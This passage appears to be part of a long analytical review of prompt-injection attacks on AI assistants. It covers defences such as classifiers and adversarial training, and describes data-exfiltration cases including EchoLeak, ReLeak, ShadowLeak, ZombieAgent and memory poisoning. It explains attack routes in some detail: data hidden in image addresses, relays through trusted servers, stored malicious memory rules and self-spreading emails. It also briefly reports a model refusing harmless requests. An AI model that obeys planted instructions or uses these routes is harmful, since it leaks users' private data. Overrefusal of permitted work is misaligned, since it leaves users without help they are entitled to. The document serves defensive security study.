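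The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack, and the rate at which GPT-4o followed the instructions ranged from 0% to 100% across them. A version chosen at random worked 52% of the time. For three independent attempts, the formula gives an 89% chance of at least one success. Trying three different versions gave a 96% chance, because an attacker who changes the wording doesn't repeat a version that has already failed. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed should do better still, though the provider may block the sender.

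Instead of repeatedly targeting one person, an attacker can send the same email to 1,000 people for almost no cost. If the email works on 0.5% of assistants, the average number of victims is five, whether or not the attempts are independent. The true number would probably be lower, since the 0.5% comes from people who could see the conversation they were attacking.

### Warnings, markers and classifiers

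The simplest defence is to tell the model which text comes from outside. An application can put markers around that text, as OpenClaw does with web pages, or warn the model not to follow instructions in it. Some applications also repeat the user's request after the outside text. If role confusion is the right explanation, none of these methods should be very reliable, because the style of the text can override a marker as it does other labels.

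The limited evidence supports this. Rahman and Kim tried putting the web page in a separate channel from the user's request, but 38.8% of their reworded attacks still worked, which is no better than without the separation. Warnings worked better, but their effect depended heavily on wording. The attack success rate fell from 31.9% to zero when the agent's instructions banned revealing the secret in any form, but was 48.8% when they listed specific forbidden behaviours without that general phrase. A developer would have to guess which wording will cover the next attack.

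Markers are still useful because other defences depend on them. A model can't learn in training to treat outside text differently unless something identifies that text. Software that restricts which tools the assistant may use after reading outside text also needs that text to be identified.

A classifier is a separate model that checks each item before the assistant reads it, and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. Tests of classifiers have given very different results. The one Rahman and Kim tried caught all their reworded attacks and raised no false alarms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 business emails. Half the emails falsely claimed that the user or the company had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other half were nearly identical but lacked this claim. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and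 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

The results probably differ because the classifiers had to recognise different kinds of attack. A web page that tells an agent to include a secret token in a message is suspicious in any context. An email saying that a reply has been approved is normal in an office, and is an attack only if the approval is false. A classifier that sees only the email can't check whether it is, so the result reflects the limits of the method more than the quality of Meta's two products.

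Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, similarly argue that whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user wants. For example, a document may ask the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An assistant asked for a summary should only mention that request, but one asked to carry out the document's instructions can treat it as a legitimate command. They add that a classifier checking items one by one can miss an attack split across several documents, and that it may not understand every language the assistant does. They surveyed nine benchmarks and found that most cover only a narrow range of attacks, so a good score may be a poor guide to the attacks a particular product will face.

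False alarms also limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. It would flag about 100 harmless emails for each real attack, and users would soon learn to ignore it. A provider can reduce false alarms by making the classifier more lenient, but more attacks get through. The email in EchoLeak got past the classifier that Microsoft had put in front of Copilot to catch such attacks.

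### Training models on attacks

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, decide how the model should respond to each, and train it to prefer that response. OpenAI trains its browser agent this way. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported that the company had found a new class of attacks in internal testing and released an adversarially trained model in response.

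Companies publish few details of such training, so the clearest evidence comes from open research. Meta's SecAlign is one of the best-known open methods. Its developers take an ordinary task and insert a second instruction into the accompanying data. They then pair an answer that does the user's task with one that follows the inserted instruction, and train the model to make the first more likely than the second.

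Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, applied SecAlign's method to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. This cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 98.9% to 2.9%. But when an attacker could try up to 800 variations on each case and keep improving the most promising ones, the success rate was 93.7%.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), had already found this problem in many published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence got past systems whose developers had reported attack success rates at or near zero. A test with a fixed list of attacks mostly measures whether the defence handles those attacks, but a real attacker can write new ones.

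SecAlign's training also had side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a 70-billion-parameter version on their business emails when the user had asked only for a summary. It sent an unauthorised reply to 88% of the emails that falsely claimed approval, compared with 54% for the model it was based on. When they asked both models to report suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the attacks and the original model flagged 89.8%. Neither model was good at working out what the user had authorised, and SecAlign had not learned to do so from its training against simple attacks.

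Chen and colleagues designed SecPO to fix two weaknesses in SecAlign. The first is that SecAlign trains on easy attacks. In each round of SecPO, one model proposes eight versions of an attack, a second scores how well each works on the model being trained, and the best version goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest attack becomes a training example.

The second weakness is in how SecAlign preserves the model's general abilities. Its training penalises the model for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, but it measures that behaviour on text that contains an attack. The original model often obeys the attacker in such text, so the penalty keeps the new model close to the behaviour that the training should remove. SecPO instead compares the new model's response to the attacked text with the original model's response to the same text without the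 attack. In effect, the model learns to respond as though the attack weren't there.

In the test where SecAlign's method let 93.7% of attacks through, training on stronger attacks reduced the figure to 60.9%, and adding the new comparison reduced it to 13.3%. Chen and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that call tools for tasks such as handling email, with Nasr and colleagues' attack method and up to 800 attempts per case. Attacks succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the untrained model, 78.8% with SecAlign's method and 8.8% (seven of 80) with SecPO. The model trained with SecPO completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

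This large improvement came from a model with 27 billion parameters and publicly available methods. Chen and colleagues report that their model is about as secure on the AgentDojo test as GPT-5.5, which is far larger and has several defences of its own. On a broader set of 1,838 fixed attacks, SecPO let through 7.6%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, so the ranking is only approximate.

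SecPO has been public only since October 2026, and many earlier defences seemed to work until other researchers designed attacks against them. Chen and colleagues have made it easier to test SecPO this way by releasing their model and an attack program that can run all 80 AgentDojo cases for under $200. They trained and tested the main model with reasoning turned off, and assume that the application always labels outside text correctly. They note that protection can make a model less useful. Claude Opus 5.0, which Anthropic designed with security in mind, completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in one benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, partly because it refused harmless requests.

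The attacks that still beat SecPO mostly present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 such cases on the broader test, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything. These attacks resemble the false claims of approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect to become more common, and they are harder to train against because people disagree about the right response. Successful attacks are also still cheap to find. On AgentDojo, finding one cost an average of $34.90 in model fees, up from $5.92 before the training.

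## Data leaks through images and links the assistant displays

If an attack gets past the training and the filters, and the model starts following instructions in a stranger's email, what the stranger gains depends on what the assistant can do. Even an assistant that only reads mail and answers questions, with no tool for sending anything, can leak data, because the application that displays its answers may contact other computers in the process.

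### How a picture can carry data out

The model can add headings, tables, links and images to its reply using a simple notation, which the application turns into a formatted page. For an image, the model writes only the address where the image is stored. The user's browser requests the image from the server at that address, usually as soon as the reply appears.

The request for an image includes its full address, which can have extra text on the end. Websites often use this text to pass on a product number or a search term. The server can record the text even if it has no picture to send back. Marketing companies have long tracked email by giving each recipient's copy an image with its own address, so they can see who opened the message when the image is requested. Many mail programs don't automatically load outside images for this reason.

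The planted instructions tell the model to find something private and put it in the address of an image in its reply. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the private text, to the attacker's server. The user sees a picture in the reply, or a gap where one failed to load. In OpenAI's terms, the sink is the display of the reply, which is easy to overlook when listing what an assistant can do.

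A link can carry data in the same way, but the browser contacts the server only when someone clicks the link. Many messaging apps, however, fetch a linked page to build a preview, which can send the data before anyone clicks. One address carries only a short extract, because the model has to write out all the leaked data, but that is enough for a password, a login code or the main terms of a contract.

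This kind of leak was well known before EchoLeak, which Willison (2025) described as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attacks rely on what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email has the first two by design, and an application that loads any image linked in the model's output provides the third.

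### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack began with one email from outside the organisation to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with genuine material. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote a reply containing an image address with private data in it, and the employee's browser then loaded the image.

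United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists email, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams as sources Copilot could draw on. The attack didn't copy all of this at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it could take any data from Copilot's context, meaning the text the model was processing at the time. An employee's question about a merger would bring the merger documents into that context alongside the attacker's email, but a question about the canteen menu might expose very little.

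*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the Aim Labs account of the attack, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". In such a violation, text from an untrusted outsider causes the model to use internal data for the outsider's benefit.

Microsoft had several other protections in place. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study, trace how the attack got past each of them:

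- **The classifier.** Microsoft screened incoming text for planted instructions. The researchers' email read like a note to a colleague, and the classifier let it through.
- **Link removal.** Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its replies, but the filter missed one of the accepted ways of writing a link.
- **The list of allowed image hosts.** The browser would load images only from servers that Microsoft had approved. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch content from other servers on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the rules allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker.

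These failures have different causes. The classifier got the purpose of a message wrong. The link filter had a gap that a programmer could close. The host list worked as Microsoft had configured it, but one approved server could reach unapproved ones.

Several layers of defence also protect less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because attackers can test an email before sending it to a victim. If three layers each independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one in a thousand would get through, provided attackers didn't adapt. But anyone with their own Copilot account can revise an email until it passes the first layer, then work on the second, and send it only when it passes them all.

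The attack let the attacker receive text that only the employee should have seen, which alone can be very damaging. But Copilot never read anything that the employee couldn't read, and the attack didn't let the attacker change files or run programs on the employee's computer. Reddy and Gujral's description of the outcome as "full privilege escalation across LLM trust boundaries" therefore needs some qualification.

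Aim Security reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. The timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025) likewise records no attacks outside research. Customers would have had trouble spotting an attack, since their browsers appeared only to load a picture from a Microsoft address. Microsoft was better placed to look for one because its own server relayed the request.

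Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. The claim depends on a narrow definition, since Willison mentions earlier cases and Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat in 2023. EchoLeak matters more for its target, a widely used office product whose maker had already built defences against this kind of attack. It showed that one unopened email could still extract private data from the product.

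### GeminiJack

In December 2025, the security company Noma Security published a similar attack, called GeminiJack, on Google's equivalent product, Gemini Enterprise. Gemini Enterprise is an assistant that searches a company's Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other connected services. GeminiJack had also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google product for building search into other applications.

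The attacker could plant instructions by sharing a document or sending an email or calendar invitation. The trigger was again an ordinary request, such as an employee asking Gemini for the company's budgets. If Gemini's search retrieved the attacker's item, the model treated the instructions in it as part of the task. It searched the connected services for sensitive terms and put what it found into the address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

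The extra search made GeminiJack potentially worse than EchoLeak. An EchoLeak attacker depended on what the employee's question had brought into the model's input, whereas a GeminiJack attacker could specify in the planted instructions what to search for. Noma warned that one planted item could expose years of email, whole calendar histories and entire collections of documents. Gemini could search all of that, but a single reply could leak only a small part of it.

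Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that index and retrieve company data. It also separated the two products, so they no longer share a model-driven search process. These changes go further than blocking one image host because they affect how outside content reaches the model as well as how data leaves. The public description is too general for outsiders to tell how well the changes would stop a reworded attack.

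### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the lab published three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three start as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. They differ in how the data leaves, as the table shows.

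| What Copilot produces | What sends the data out | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in the reply | The user's browser, by way of Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| A link in a saved file | Microsoft's background processing of files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| A program | The sandbox where Copilot runs code | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak, but uses Bing instead of Teams. Copilot put the data in an image address, the browser requested the image from Bing, and Bing's servers passed the request to the attacker. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had already used a similar channel, though that attack needed a click. Cato made its first report to Microsoft on 29 July, so some version of the Bing channel was still open at least six weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak.

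The second attack worked without displaying anything in the reply. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's software then followed the link while processing the file. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even though the user had never opened the file.

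The request came from Microsoft's servers, so neither the browser's list of allowed hosts nor a company's monitoring of its employees' computers would have caught it. ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT, also sent data from the provider's servers without displaying anything. The saved-file attack also required Copilot to have permission to create files. That permission was enough to get data out, even though the file goes into the user's own storage.

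In the third attack, Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server. Copilot's code interpreter runs Python programs inside a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allows no network traffic in or out, but the researchers found a way around this restriction. Antipov reports that the severity score for the flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Assistants that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

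This attack ran code on Microsoft's machines, so it was not remote code execution on the user's computer. An attacker couldn't have used it to install software on the employee's laptop, for example. The program could send out only the data that Copilot gave it or that the sandbox already held.

Cato knows of no affected customers and no use of these flaws by criminals. Early reports describe only a brief response from Microsoft. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's advisory says that customers don't need to do anything because the fixes are on Microsoft's servers. The article's subheading also credits Microsoft with saying that no customers were affected, but the body attributes this to Cato, and only as far as Cato knows. When the article appeared, two of the three identifiers had no public record, so outsiders had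 little official detail to check.

### Closing one exit at a time

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Faisal, Antipov and Pixel Magazine quote no response from Microsoft to this criticism. Cato has a commercial interest because it sells security products for AI systems, but its evidence is fairly strong. The same kind of email worked with the same kind of trigger about a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

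After SearchLeak, researchers had expected more attacks like this, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*. The article noted that the patch closed the route Varonis had documented but left the underlying architecture unchanged.

Another possible way for data to leak had appeared in Excel in March 2026. CVE-2026-26144 is a cross-site scripting flaw, meaning that the software placed text from an outsider into a web page without first removing any code in it. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which warns that an attacker might cause Copilot's Agent mode to send data out over a network connection it wasn't supposed to have. The advisory describes the possible attack as zero-click and says that previewing a file would not trigger it.

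Microsoft's short description does not explain what would trigger the attack or whether the attacker had to plant instructions for the model. This may have been an ordinary software flaw that happened to leak data through Copilot, so it is weaker evidence about prompt injection than ReLeak is.

Public records also differ on whether the victim had to do anything. vuln.today's *365 Apps CVE-2026-26144* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 with no user interaction, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) gives 4.7 with interaction required. The STAR Labs entry seems to mix two ratings, because it also lists an adjusted score of 6.5, and under the scoring rules the adjustment can only lower the original score. A score of 7.5 would adjust to 6.5, so the rating without user interaction is probably right. STAR Labs records Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw and that exploitation was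 unlikely.

The simplest explanation for this series of flaws is that Copilot keeps gaining features. Displaying images, saving files and running code are all useful, but each created a new way for data to leak. Fixing one leak doesn't prevent the next, and product teams may add features faster than security teams can check them.

Microsoft's approach does have an advantage, though. The tests of training and filters suggest that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never follow planted instructions. A block on network traffic works no matter how persuasive the email is, unless it has a bug, which engineers can find and fix. In the case of the sandbox flaw, the policy of allowing no traffic was right, but Microsoft had failed to enforce it fully. It fixed the problem within about seven weeks of Cato's first report, and the fix should protect against any email that tries the same route.

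The number of new attacks also partly reflects how hard people are looking for them. Cato's researchers found these flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, studied why Copilot had refused and adjusted the next attempt. This kind of search would probably have found flaws in the Copilot of 2025 too, so three discoveries in one summer don't prove that the product has become less secure. However, attackers can run similar searches, and they don't report what they find.

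The Bing attack is the hardest of the three to excuse, because EchoLeak had already shown that a trusted Microsoft server could pass data to an untrusted one, and SearchLeak had shown that Bing could do it. Microsoft could have checked every approved server for the same behaviour, but it either did not or missed a case. The Bing flaw was the last that Microsoft fixed, almost three months after Cato's final report on 20 August. Bing has many legitimate reasons to fetch images from other sites, which may have made the flaw harder to fix.

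### Host lists, link removal and output filters

A list of allowed image hosts is usually part of a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with the page. If the model writes an image address on any other server, the browser does not contact that server. This is a much firmer control than a warning in the prompt, because the browser enforces it whatever the model or the attacker writes.

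Its weakness is that the list normally approves whole servers. A large company runs many services under its own name, and any of them can become a route if it does one of the following:

- It fetches content from an address that someone else supplies, as Teams and Bing did.
- It redirects visitors to other sites.
- It lets members of the public host their own pages or programs and see the requests that arrive.

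Google had the last of these problems in 2023. Its chatbot Bard loaded images only from approved hosts, including Google's own. Bard's developers presumably trusted those hosts because they belonged to Google, but Google lets anyone run small programs on some of its servers through its Apps Script service. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used one of these programs to collect data from a Bard conversation, and Google then fixed the flaw.

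A developer can make the list stricter by approving only a particular folder on a particular server, or only images that the application itself has made or copied. The safest choice is to load no outside images. A mail assistant loses little functionality this way, because users rarely need pictures from the web in a summary of their inbox, and the application can draw charts and store them on its own server.

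OpenAI has described another approach, in which its systems check whether the exact address already appears in an independent index of public web pages before opening it automatically. An address the model has just made up to hold someone's bank balance won't be in the index, even if the server is well known. This check is stricter than a host list, but it also keeps some harmless new or private pages from opening automatically, so the user has to decide whether to open them.

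Link-removal software checks the reply before the user sees it and either deletes outside links or shows them as plain text. To be reliable, it has to recognise every form of link that the display software recognises, and in EchoLeak it missed one. Developers can avoid this mismatch by removing links after the display software has built the page, so that only one program interprets the notation. The application can still provide the source links users want by adding them from its own record of what it searched, without relying on addresses written by the model.

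An output filter checks the finished reply for signs of a leak. Searching the whole reply for private data doesn't work well for a personal assistant, because its replies are supposed to contain private data, such as a hotel booking code the user asked for. A filter works better if it checks only the addresses of images and links, where a booking code or a paragraph from an email shouldn't appear. Even then, a model can disguise the data so that the filter doesn't recognise it. Many applications also display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an image may load before a filter that waits for the whole reply has started.

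Reddy and Gujral recommend stricter host lists, better output filtering, and controls that take account of where each piece of text came from. In ReLeak, even a perfect check on the displayed reply would have stopped only the image attack, because the other two attacks sent the data from a saved file and a running program. Microsoft had to block those routes on its own servers, where customers cannot see the traffic or change the rules.

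## Data leaks from the provider's servers, and planted instructions that stay in memory

In ReLeak's saved-file and sandbox attacks, the data left from Microsoft's servers instead of the employee's browser. This is simpler for attackers when the assistant can open web addresses itself. If planted instructions get the model to open an address containing private text, the provider's server makes the request.

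When the assistant leaks data by opening a page from the provider's cloud, the user's company sees only an employee using the assistant. *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory by the security company Radware, points out that a company can't fix this with a strict list of approved sites, because the request never crosses the company's network. OpenAI lets some business and education customers review records of what connected apps have done, but those records include only what OpenAI chooses to record.

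### ShadowLeak

Radware found ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web during the same task. Radware's full technical account, *ShadowLeak*, describes an email that looked like a note about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the assistant. The test mailbox held a separate HR message with an employee's name and home address.

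The user triggered the attack by asking Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee. Deep Research read both messages, then opened a web address on the researchers' server with the employee's details in it. It didn't ask for confirmation, and ChatGPT showed no sign of the leak. In the terms used earlier, the attack was zero-click on a question.

The researchers' first attempts failed. ChatGPT refused plain requests to send personal data, and it looked up the unfamiliar address in a search engine instead of opening it. Later attempts got it to open the address, but sometimes without the data. ChatGPT displayed some of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what was stopping each attempt. Eventually, they had it disguise the data before sending it.

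Radware reports that this version worked every time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same text as Radware's and reports a 50% success rate with the same user request. The two companies may have tested different variants, or OpenAI may have changed the product between the tests. Even 50% is a high success rate for an attack that requires sending only one email.

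Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and says that OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) dates the fix to 3 September. In Radware's timeline, that is when OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware hadn't seen anyone exploit it. This is weak reassurance because most of the evidence of an attack would be on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's comment to The Record doesn't mention whether the company had searched for earlier attacks.

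OpenAI fixed the flaw, so the phrase "impossible to prevent" in Radware's advisory is true at most for the employee who receives the email. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but expected the same approach to work through other connectors, including Google Drive, Outlook and Microsoft Teams.

### ZombieAgent and the rules on web addresses

After ShadowLeak, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as they appeared, so it could no longer add somebody's name to the end of one. But ChatGPT could still choose which addresses to open, and a series of requests could spell out a name. Zvika Babo, a Radware researcher, wrote an email containing many fixed addresses, and his server worked out the private data from the ones ChatGPT opened.

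ZombieAgent also worked outside Deep Research. The email stayed in the inbox until the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. By then ChatGPT could also connect to services such as Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and Jira, any of which could hold both private data and text written by strangers. Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

Radware doesn't explain the fix. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described the check against an index of public web addresses. This rule is stronger than leaving addresses unchanged, because an attacker's newly made addresses should fail it. When an address fails, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. The check still judges one address at a time, so it might miss data that the model conveys by choosing among public addresses. Embrace The Red's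 *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* similarly concludes that attacks have become more complex but "it's not a solved problem".

By March 2026, OpenAI had extended its checks to the searches and page visits that Deep Research makes. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI's software either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for consent. Showing the information is better than simply asking whether to continue, because a user can recognise their own home address, though probably not a disguised version of it.

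OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes most of these routes. It turns off Deep Research and agent mode and restricts images and connected apps, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). Willison (2026) noted in June that the setting was reaching personal accounts, including free ones.

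Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the model from reading or following planted instructions, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent every leak. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw, since patched, that let chat data leak even with the setting on. Users also give up a lot for this protection, since those who connected Gmail to Deep Research presumably wanted to use the two together.

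### The Grok leak

This problem also affects providers other than OpenAI. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (20 August 2026), by Adversa AI, a company that sells security software for AI agents, reports a leak from xAI's chatbot Grok. The researchers planted instructions on a web page and asked Grok to summarise the page. Grok sent their server the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts without warning the user or asking for consent.

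Adversa's headline refers to "chat histories", but its description covers only the user's prompts in the current conversation. Those prompts can still be sensitive. In the demonstration, the user had been discussing their health. The attack relied on ordinary chatbot permissions, since Grok could browse the web, run code and had access to the conversation, and it didn't need a connected mailbox.

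The "zero-click" label is debatable here because the user asked Grok to read the attacker's page, even though they didn't click a link. The victim in Imperva's test similarly gave the assistant a contact card. An attacker would have to get people to ask about a particular page, or hope that Grok found it while answering another question. Adversa demonstrated the attack only with a direct request to read the page.

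Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but didn't say when it would act. Adversa sent further messages on 4 and 10 August, and the attack still worked on 19 August. xAI hadn't answered those messages when Adversa published its findings, which left out the text needed to repeat the attack. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026), which appeared five days later, also reported that xAI had taken no action. Neither company mentions a fix or a public explanation from xAI.

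### Instructions that outlive the conversation

A language model doesn't retain information from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT seems to remember that a user is vegetarian, the application has saved a note and copied it into the model's input for a later chat. ChatGPT can create, edit and delete these notes itself, and the feature is on by default. If an attacker's text gets into the notes, it stays there after the chat is closed.

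OpenAI had anticipated some of this danger. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat after using a connector, which prevented instructions in an email from directly adding notes to memory. It also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still read its memory before using a connector, and it could save notes if a file the user had uploaded contained instructions to do so.

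Babo combined these two gaps. He prepared a file with planted instructions, and when the user shared it with ChatGPT, the model saved two rules to memory. The first was to read an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and the second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. In later chats, ChatGPT read the rules, followed the instructions in the email and leaked data before it answered the user's question. The addresses it opened to leak the data came from the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't apply.

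The memory attack was not zero-click, because the user had to share the attacker's file, even if only once. The ZombieAgent email that leaked data a single time required no such action. Radware's press release (2026) obscures this difference by describing ZombieAgent as zero-click and then presenting the lasting takeover as a more advanced stage of it.

Stored instructions can also do harm without a leak. Babo altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so a false note could still distort an answer with the setting on. Other products have had similar problems. Varonis got Copilot to save text from a web page in its CoSnitch research, and HiddenLayer's OpenClaw demonstration left instructions for later sessions.

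The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before the fix. The entry labels this summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Radware's technical account describes only demonstrations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) mentions no victims either.

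The error may have come from Radware's press release, in which an executive says that companies' inability to see what agents do in the cloud is a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". The release also lists that sentence among its "forward-looking statements", a legal term for expectations that may prove wrong, and gives no example of an attack. OpenAI's comments to The Record concerned ShadowLeak and don't confirm any theft. The public evidence therefore indicates that the attack worked, but there are no known victims, and any victims would have had little chance of finding out.

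### Why each memory needs a record of its source

When ChatGPT reads an uploaded file, the application can identify the text as coming from a file. If the model then saves a note saying "always check this sender's messages first" and the application stores only the note, that information is lost. In the next chat, the note appears among facts that the user did supply, and neither the model nor the application can distinguish it from them, so the planted text gets more trust than it had in the file.

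Each note in the assistant's memory should carry a record of which email, file or page it came from, when the model saved it, and whether the user approved it. The application could then refuse to let notes from outside content start a tool call, and users could see that a supposed preference came from a stranger's document. After discovering an attack, the provider could find and delete every note derived from the same item without having to search the whole memory for anything odd.

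The application has to record the source itself, because a model that follows planted instructions may also follow one to name the user as the source. The record also has to show who wrote the text, who may not be the person who supplied it. OpenAI's rules blocked memory when a connector was in use but let an uploaded file change it, even though a stranger can write a file as easily as an email.

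It is harder to decide how far to trust a note that draws on several sources. Suppose the user says they are planning a trip, the assistant reads a hotel's email, and the model saves a note about the user's travel plans. The cautious choice is to trust the note no more than the hotel's email. But an assistant that reads mail all day would then produce hardly any trusted notes, so it would have to ask the user to confirm the important ones. Even a perfect record of each note's sources wouldn't show whether the note is true, but the application could use it to see that an outsider supplied the medical history, and so have a reason to check that history before giving advice.

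Adversa recommends tracking sources more widely, so that an agent can refuse a tool call whose details came from a page it fetched. It advises companies to ask about source tracking before they buy an assistant. Tracking is especially useful for memory, because a suspicious answer in March may come from a file the user uploaded in January.

### Emails that spread themselves

Planted instructions can persist in one account through the assistant's memory, and email could spread them to other accounts. Greshake and colleagues suggested this possibility in 2023, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a laboratory version in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), which they named Morris II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. An email led a test assistant to copy the planted instructions into its own outgoing message, where the next recipient's assistant could read them. The researchers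 used this method to send spam and extract personal data, but only in a system they had built, with models that are now old.

ZombieAgent applied part of this idea to a commercial product. The planted email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and leak them to Radware's server, which then sent the same email to those people. Because the server sent the emails, ChatGPT only needed to be able to read mail and open web pages. The attack also depended on that server, so defenders could stop the spread by shutting it down or blocking its emails. Radware doesn't report how many accounts the attack passed through in its tests, and neither Radware nor Infosecurity Magazine describes any spread outside those tests.

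Such an attack grows only if each victim leads to more than one new victim on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that the email goes to 50 contacts, a fifth of them use a vulnerable assistant, and half of those assistants read it. Five assistants then process the instructions, so the attack grows only if the instructions succeed more than 20% of the time. At the 50% that OpenAI reported for the ShadowLeak email, each victim would lead to 2.5 more on average. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, the attack would die out almost immediately. Growth would also slow as the same people received the email repeatedly, but the example shows why a modest improvement in resistance could matter a great deal.

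The two designs also need different defences. Morris II sends emails from the victim's own account, so asking the user to approve each email before it is sent would give them a chance to stop it. Approval wouldn't help against ZombieAgent, because the assistant leaks the addresses by opening web pages and the attacker sends the emails. However, ZombieAgent's emails are easier for a mail filter to block because they come from a stranger, while Morris II's come from someone the recipient knows.

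## Attacks that act through the user's accounts and browser

ZombieAgent required only an assistant that could read the inbox and open web pages. An attacker can do much more with an assistant that can also make changes on the user's behalf. It can send mail from the user's address, delete a meeting, share a folder or turn on the heating, and to everyone else the user appears to have done these things.

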